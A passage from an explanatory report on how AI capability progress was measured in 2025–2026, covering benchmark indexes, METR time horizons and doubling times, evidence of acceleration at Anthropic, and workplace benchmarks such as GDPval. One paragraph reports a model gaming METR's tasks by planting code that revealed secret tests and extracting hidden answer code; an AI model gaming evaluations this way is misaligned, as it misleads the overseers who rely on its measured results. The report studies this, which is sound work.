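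The general pattern has two possible explanations. One is that a single underlying ability affects performance on all these tests, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. The other is that the abilities are separate and companies work on them all at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. Burnham thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. If he is right, models will keep improving broadly only while companies keep paying for each improvement.

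Scores on different benchmarks also agree more when the models were released years apart. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that such models differ on almost any task. A 2026 model will beat a 2022 model at both chemistry and programming, even if the two skills have little to do with each other. The ECI is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models from different years than for ranking two released in the same month.

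Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 on the maths index and 155 on the general one does as well at maths as we would expect from a model with a general score of 160. But the indexes can't show whether models have improved faster at maths than at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

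### "Still employable"

One reader of the Policy Lab's results objected that models can't have passed average people, skilled generalists or experts in any ordinary sense, because all three groups are still employable. The reader thought the results show only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, and that the names of the groups obscure this.

The Policy Lab replied that it had never claimed models could replace these people. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as unclear goals, dealing with other people and long projects. But it defended the comparison because experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and scored lower than the leading models.

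The reply is right about GPQA Diamond, which specialists did take, but wrong about MMLU, where the expert score is an estimate. The reader also has a point about the names, because "domain expert" describes a person's whole competence, while the level on the scale comes from multiple-choice questions on two tests.

### Four abilities instead of one

A later version of the human-anchored scale, from the end of August 2026, keeps the tests that people find easy and rates each test-taker on four abilities. To predict a score on a benchmark, the researchers multiply each ability by the benchmark's weight for it, add the results and subtract the benchmark's difficulty. The curve that converts this total into a predicted score now starts at the chance score, so guessing on a four-option test no longer counts as ability.

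The researchers named the four abilities after looking at which benchmarks depended most on each one:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Leading models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average human, still below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (doing long tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
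| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unclear, since the main tests have no scores from models released after mid-2024 |

This version is much better than a single ability at predicting scores that the researchers held back. It also shows jaggedness more believably, since a model can be above all the experts in one row and below them in another. Models' lead in science partly reflects how much they remember. Specialists scored only 43.3% on one test of chemistry knowledge, probably because no chemist knows the whole field, while the best model scored 80.9%.

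But four abilities are harder to estimate than one, and only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without further assumptions, each run of the calculation gave one of two different sets of ability estimates. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and assumed that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. In this version, the order of experts and skilled generalists is an assumption, so it is no longer evidence that the scale works.

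Even with these assumptions, only six of the ten runs of the calculation gave the results in the table. In the other four, the leading models were still below the average human in fluid intelligence and close to passing every human group in agentic capabilities. Both sets of results fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from these data whether models had passed the average person at abstract puzzles.

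The researchers also moved some human scores to different groups. The gold medallist's 90% on MATH, one of the two scores used to set the top-performer level in March, now counts towards domain experts. They moved the 89.8% estimate on MMLU from domain experts to a new group for the best secondary school students.

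## 2025 to 2026: is progress exponential, and has it sped up?

Models have improved on every scale that compares them across several years, but the improvement could be steady, speeding up or slowing down. Many people call AI progress *exponential*, which means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, like savings that double every ten years. Whether the word fits depends on which quantity they plot.

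### The vertical axis

A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, because it has to stop at 100%. Suppose that the best model's ability rises by one logit a year, in the units of the item response model, and that each year's model takes the same test:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 0.14 |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.37 |
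| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 20 |

All three columns describe the same models. Ability rises in a straight line. The score rises fastest in the middle and then flattens, so someone who watched only the score might report a breakthrough in year 2 and a slowdown in year 5. The odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, grow exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every year.

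A run of saturated tests doesn't settle the question either. It shows that models kept improving, but not whether the later improvements were larger than the earlier ones, because how quickly models saturated each test depended partly on how hard its makers had made it.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI has this problem. We need an *interval scale*, on which every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius, to say that progress is exponential or that it has stalled. Test scores usually rank models correctly, but we can't use them to measure how much better one model is than another. The value of a point also changes along the scale. Lewis notes that if the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and raising the success rate after that would matter less.

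He is right about percentages. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring models in a unit that means something outside the test, such as hours of work.

### How a time horizon works

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed such a unit in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model may need only a few minutes.

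Most of the tasks involve software or AI research. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives the examples of fixing a simple bug, which takes a person a few minutes, and building a complete software library, which takes eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the three steps of the calculation.

First, METR finds out how long each task takes people with the right expertise. It averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time where it has none to average.

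Second, the model attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. We can write the curve as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*))),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Taking the logarithm makes every doubling an equal step, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one day to two.

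Third, METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does the same at 80%, which gives a shorter horizon.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows how far apart the two can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

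*β* = ln 4 / 3.4 ≈ 0.41.

The odds of success therefore fall by about a third each time task length doubles. If the curve held for very short tasks too, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes, and 99% on tasks of about seven seconds. METR has too little data to test such extreme values, but on this curve the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises.

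The reliability we need depends on the use. A 50% success rate can be very valuable to a programmer who checks each result and throws away the failures, as the discussion in Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out. The same rate would be disastrous in a product that sends its output straight to customers, which may need a success rate of 95% to 99.9%.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a blog post on the same study, reports that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. METR suggests that models often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. This can't be the whole explanation, because if a model had the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1 times its 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly 11, so the model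 must fail some short tasks while completing some much longer ones.

### From seven months to under four

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives its estimates for several leading models. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
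|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

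A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with these ranges. For the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

The *doubling time* is the time the horizon takes to double. METR's original estimate was about seven months, from models released between 2019 and 2025. The estimates are shorter if we start later:

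| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row of the newer estimates uses their old results.)

The evidence for faster growth since 2023 is fairly good. The 95% range for the doubling time since then is 107 to 161 days on the newer tasks, just below the 162 to 223 days for the whole period on the original tasks. The 89-day figure is less certain because it comes from fewer models over a shorter time. Small changes in doubling time also have large effects on yearly growth, so the corresponding estimate of "17 times a year" depends heavily on a handful of data points.

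*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, extended its tests of the skills needed for AI research. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), or about tenfold growth a year. This is between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so progress had continued at roughly its recent pace, with no clear sign of a further speed-up on this measure.

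METR's update added much longer tasks and tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one judgment task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored and found none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

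These failures fit the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt, as it can in much of programming and mathematics. It is harder to use for teaching a model to choose a research question, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

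METR's staff design tests for a living, so a test design that they would want to use meets a high standard. Even so, the exponential trend comes mostly from tasks with a clear measure of success, and one round of judgment tasks can't show how quickly models are improving at tasks without one. METR had begun to test such skills earlier. Its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 included a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026).

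### The same progress as a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks. The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. This growth is linear, while METR's horizon grows exponentially, but both can describe the same progress.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that connects them. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. So

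horizon after the gain = horizon before × 2^(ECI gain / 5).

A gain of 15 points is three doublings, so the horizon becomes eight times as long in a year and doubles every four months. Other estimates of ECI growth give similar answers:

| ECI points per year | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (Epoch AI, since late 2024) | 2.8 | 4.3 months |
| 15 | 3.0 | 4.0 months |
| 16.4 (OpenAI, since August 2025) | 3.3 | 3.7 months |

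The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure comes from its own version of the index. The resulting 3.7 months is reassuringly close to METR's 3.6, but the two measures aren't fully independent, because the rule that converts one into the other came from METR's results.

Neither the straight line on the ECI nor the curve on METR's chart settles whether progress is exponential, because the shape of each depends on which steps its scale counts as equal. A 10-point gain is the same size anywhere on the ECI, but on a plot of hours, the step from 10 hours to 20 is ten times as large as the step from one hour to two. Progress since 2024 has been close to steady on both the ECI and a logarithmic plot of the horizon, and neither shows it levelling off.

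The rule is less reliable for models beyond the range that METR can test. *Over eight months of progress in two* used a similar conversion to estimate a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's ECI gain over Opus 4.6 corresponded to 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so its result neither confirms nor rules out the estimate.

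### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Even if the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since 2024, that line could be steeper than the one before it. Epoch AI estimated early on that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI then looked for a change of pace in four measures, including the ECI and METR's 50% horizon. It found an acceleration in three of them, at about the time the first reasoning models, such as o1, appeared in 2024, which makes a real change plausible. But the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

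OpenAI has published a different kind of measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better. OpenAI measures it in base models, which have finished the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but haven't yet been trained to reason at length or follow instructions.

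According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. It improved again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a lot by GPT-6.2. A chart of perplexity would therefore show a long pause in the same years when Epoch AI found an acceleration. These findings are compatible if most of the gains from 2023 to 2025 came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

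This comparison illustrates Lewis's problem, since the speed-up can appear in 2024 or in 2026 depending on the measure. Perplexity leaves out at least half of what makes a model useful. It also depends on how the model splits text into pieces, which makes models from different companies hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

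### METR's report on Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a recent acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic, where METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its report on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, interviews with staff, and scores for models the public hadn't seen, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

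Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for uncertainty that the statistics leave out.

Three unreleased models affect the result. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and adding newer models raised this to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

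METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would have risen only to about 1.2. METR said this share was very uncertain, but it was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thought none of them could explain why it had lasted.

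Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Infobae reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR admits that readers have to trust its judgment more than they should. The remaining evidence includes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

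Other explanations could account for at least part of the acceleration. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible gain came from catching up with the leading companies. A trailing company can grow faster than the leaders for a while by adopting methods others have already shown to work. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

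Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised similar doubts about Mythos in the spring. One unusually good model could be a fluke. Anthropic might also have made an unusually large increase in training computation for Mythos, which costs about five times as much to use and so may be about five times as large. That increase would bring future gains forward, but Anthropic couldn't repeat it every few months.

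METR's finding on computing power counts against the last explanation, and METR saw data that outside economists didn't. But spending also pays for staff and data, so Imas and Garicano could be partly right even if METR is right. If catching up is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should fall back towards everyone else's now that its models are among the best.

Evidence from other companies points to a smaller change. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 ECI points a year is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the whole frontier, and the two periods overlap. If progress across the whole frontier had become 1.9 times as fast, we would expect the doubling time to fall from four months to about two. The reported doubling time is much longer, at 3.6 months, but a trend fitted to several years of models would be slow to show a change that began in late 2025.

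METR listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But automating more research tasks could speed progress up further.

### How far to trust the horizon

The trend in METR's chart is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. Most of the standard objections are about the second.

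The first concerns the longest tasks. To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could show where its limit was. The range for its horizon, 5 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that we can't tell whether the jump to Opus 4.6 was a real acceleration or a statistical accident.

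METR has tried to fix this by adding harder tasks. Most tasks in its original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The update, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Opus 4.5, the top of the estimated range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the original 14, and estimated the times for the rest. Hiring several experts to spend days on the same task is expensive, so the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, have the weakest human data.

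A reanalysis published on 29 November tested how much this matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and for people who tried a task and failed. The results were very different for horizons and for doubling times:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the ranges around the horizons by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
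- If METR's times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The doubling time hardly changes because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If each horizon is really 2.3 times as long, the line on a logarithmic plot moves up but keeps its slope.

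An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish sooner than the typical expert. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon is growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its task set in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made growth look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new set better overall, but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. It says the change showed how important it is to define which tasks the horizon is supposed to represent.

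Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers, because METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased. METR itself had listed ways in which its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, so none can depend much on open-ended judgment. The tasks involve no coordination with other people or AI systems, resources are seldom limited, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences.

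METR also rated how messy its tasks were. Among tasks that took people at least a minute, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. His criticism is fair as it applies to how people used the chart, but the scores come from models available by early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour. They show that messy tasks were harder for models, but not how fast models have improved at them since.

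Sydney Von Arx of METR has also said that people read too much into the chart, the journalist Derek Thompson reports. One common mistake is to think that a 12-hour horizon means a model can do anything a person does in 12 hours. METR's times are also those of a generally skilled programmer. Someone who already knows the field or project might work up to ten times faster, Naam notes, and the model's horizon would be much shorter if measured against that person.

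Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts, so a single figure would mean little. If later models cheat more, or hide it better, part of the upward trend could come from cheating.

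### What forecasters expect

A small difference in doubling time becomes a large one within two years. Suppose we start with Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and extend the trend by 22 months, to the end of 2027:

| Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 | In working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 106 hours | 2.6 |
| 4 months | 540 hours | 14 |
| 3.6 months | 830 hours | 21 |

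The starting point matters just as much. With a four-month doubling time, the result is about 6 weeks if the true starting value is 5 hours and about 75 weeks if it is 66 hours.

Those who expect fast progress think the doubling time will shrink. Their main reason is *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. In thezvi's view, a simple extrapolation of METR's report on Anthropic puts full RSI less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation and wasn't confident in its conclusion.

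A second argument for a shrinking doubling time is that a month of work usually consists of many shorter tasks. Once a model can divide up a project and check the parts, going from one-month projects to two-month ones may take little extra skill. The horizon could then grow much faster even if ability rose at the same pace as before, which is another reason to be careful about treating long horizons as a measure of ability.

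To see how much a shrinking doubling time matters, suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The formula predicts an infinite horizon after 40 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so growth must stop following the curve at some point, and forecasters who use such a curve need to estimate when.

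Those who expect slower progress doubt that the trend carries over to real work, or that it can last. Naam argues that the horizons inside AI companies are far shorter than the benchmarks imply and growing more slowly. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed much of the recent speed to rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning. A company can increase this spending tenfold at little cost while it is a tiny part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The post therefore predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, although its median estimate was still three years until AI could match people generally.

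### How earlier forecasts did

Some forecasts of this trend have been too fast and others too slow. The most famous is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. It used a curve whose doubling time shrinks. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. One of them thought an eightfold rise in the remaining months was very unlikely.

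That commenter was right. Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November. Claude Mythos Preview then reached four hours in early 2026, a few months later than the curve implied. Todd had expected it to reach about six hours.

Other forecasters underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member explained in March 2026 why their end-of-year forecast of 24 hours, made about two months earlier, already looked too low. Models had recently built a web browser and a compiler, tasks that would take a person weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect. The new guess was more than 100 hours, if that could still be measured.

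| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's note of March 2025 on the pace since 2024 | A doubling every 3 to 5 months | 3.6 months, as reported in November 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon at the end of 2025 | 4 hours | About 27 minutes, then 4 hours in early 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified score in August 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| Todd, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon | About 6 hours | 4 hours |
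| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | 10 times a year, slowing in 2026 or 2027 | About 10 times a year, no slowdown visible by November 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on how much AI would speed up research in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, if METR's 80% share is right |

METR's own note did best. Using only six data points, it speculated that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months. Its result is also the least likely to be luck, since METR has changed its tasks twice since then and still gets an estimate in that range.

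*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. On its original curve, models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam cites an estimate by Todd, based on Anthropic's index, that the best models complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, with 80% success. But the scenario also predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and thezvi estimates that the speedup at Anthropic is several months ahead of that prediction.

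## 2025 to 2026: test scores against real work

Todd's estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours comes from benchmark scores, but an employer wants to know whether finished work is good enough to use. From autumn 2025, researchers built tests from paid work. In 2026, OpenAI and Google also published records of how often AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) succeeded at tasks inside the two companies.

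### GDPval: comparing models with professionals

OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American gross domestic product, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and video editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task might be to write a legal brief or a care plan for a patient.

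To score a model, OpenAI asks a professional to compare the model's work with that of a human expert in the same occupation, without revealing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the model's work as better than the expert's or equally good.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, at 47.6%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

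Ties count toward a model's score, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 50% if graders never called a tie, and more if they did. If 20% of comparisons were ties, it would win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%. Opus 4.1 was therefore a little below the professionals. GPT-5.4 lost only 17% of its comparisons, so it was above them unless about two-thirds were ties.

GDPval's tasks are realistic, but each comes with clear instructions and the files the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. It doesn't have to find out what a client wants or revise a draft after criticism. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care and expense that went into GDPval but argues that complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

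### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests models on 240 complete freelance projects. The projects include architectural plans, product animations and small video games, and freelancers took about 29 hours on average to finish one. Evaluators look at the client's brief and the freelancer's work, and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work.

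The best system at launch, the agent Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it had won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons on GDPval a month earlier. These scores are a year old, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis released in June 2026, is closer to ordinary office work. Each of its 91 tasks is part of a business project lasting several weeks. The model must find what it needs among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files, and produce work that meets a list of criteria. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

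Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced something unusable. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. The stronger models' mistakes may be more troublesome for an employer, because the work looks finished and a manager would have to search the same files to notice what is missing.

| Test | What counts as success | Best score |
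|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional judges the work at least as good as another professional's | 47.6% in September 2025, 83.0% in March 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the whole project | 2.5% in October 2025 |
| AA-Briefcase | The work meets every criterion | 3% in June 2026 |

### How the scoring rule changes the result

The same work can score 77% under one of these rules and 12% under another. Suppose a task has 20 requirements. A model meets each one 90% of the time and a professional 85%, and their mistakes are independent. A grader prefers whichever work meets more requirements.

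The model then wins or ties about 77% of the comparisons, so it counts as better than the professional under GDPval's rule. But it meets all 20 requirements only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time, and the professional only 0.85²⁰ ≈ 4% of the time, so both usually fail under AA-Briefcase's rule.

To interpret a score of 3%, we would therefore need to know how often experienced office workers meet every criterion when they have the same files. The score alone doesn't show that people would do much better on the same tasks.

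The rule explains much of the difference between GDPval and AA-Briefcase, but not all of it, because on 31 of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase no model met even half of the criteria. The rule explains less of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators also had a person's work to compare with the model's. Those projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, and many needed video or 3D design, which language models were bad at in 2025.

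Which rule is more useful depends on whether someone will check the work. A lawyer who is going to edit a draft anyway will want the better draft, even if it has two mistakes. If nobody is going to check the draft, one mistake may make it worthless.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's researchers give agents thousands of real tasks, so the company can measure success without writing a test. For the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent doing it had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

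Leaving out those sessions could bias the results in either direction. Suppose the classifier can't label 20 of 100 sessions and labels half of the other 80 as successes. The reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an updated method and counted how often agents finished without human help:

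| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. These rates cover tasks from 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The second and fourth rows come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

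| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
| Building environments in which to train or test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did best at watching and explaining things and worst at building software that other people or systems would depend on.

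Because of these differences, the overall rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If 10% of the agents' tasks were monitoring and 90% were writing the code in the last row, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 25 ≈ 30%. With an even split, it would be 52%. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks. If the researchers also chose harder tasks within each time band, the agents improved by more than the table suggests. The rates rose so much that better models probably explain part of the gain, but we can't tell how much.

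"Without help" is also a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work may still save its user most of the day. In a survey of 101 staff, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find agents very useful even though the agents fail at most of the longer tasks.

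Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic based the figure partly on Claude's own ratings. Supervised tasks can count towards Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's, so the two figures don't show which company's agents are better.

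### Naam's argument

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argued in November 2026 that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. On real work, he puts 80% time horizons at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The estimates he gets by converting the models' ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long:

41 × 9 minutes ≈ 6 hours, and 33 × 16 minutes ≈ 9 hours.

Some of this gap comes from the benchmark-based estimates. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured for the models in Naam's chart was four hours, so the estimates of six and nine hours extrapolate the ECI rule beyond the data it was based on.

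OpenAI's published rates support the 16 minutes. Assume that success falls with task length along the same kind of curve that METR uses, and that a typical task in the two-to-four-hour band takes 2.8 hours and one in the next band twice as long. The October scores in logits are

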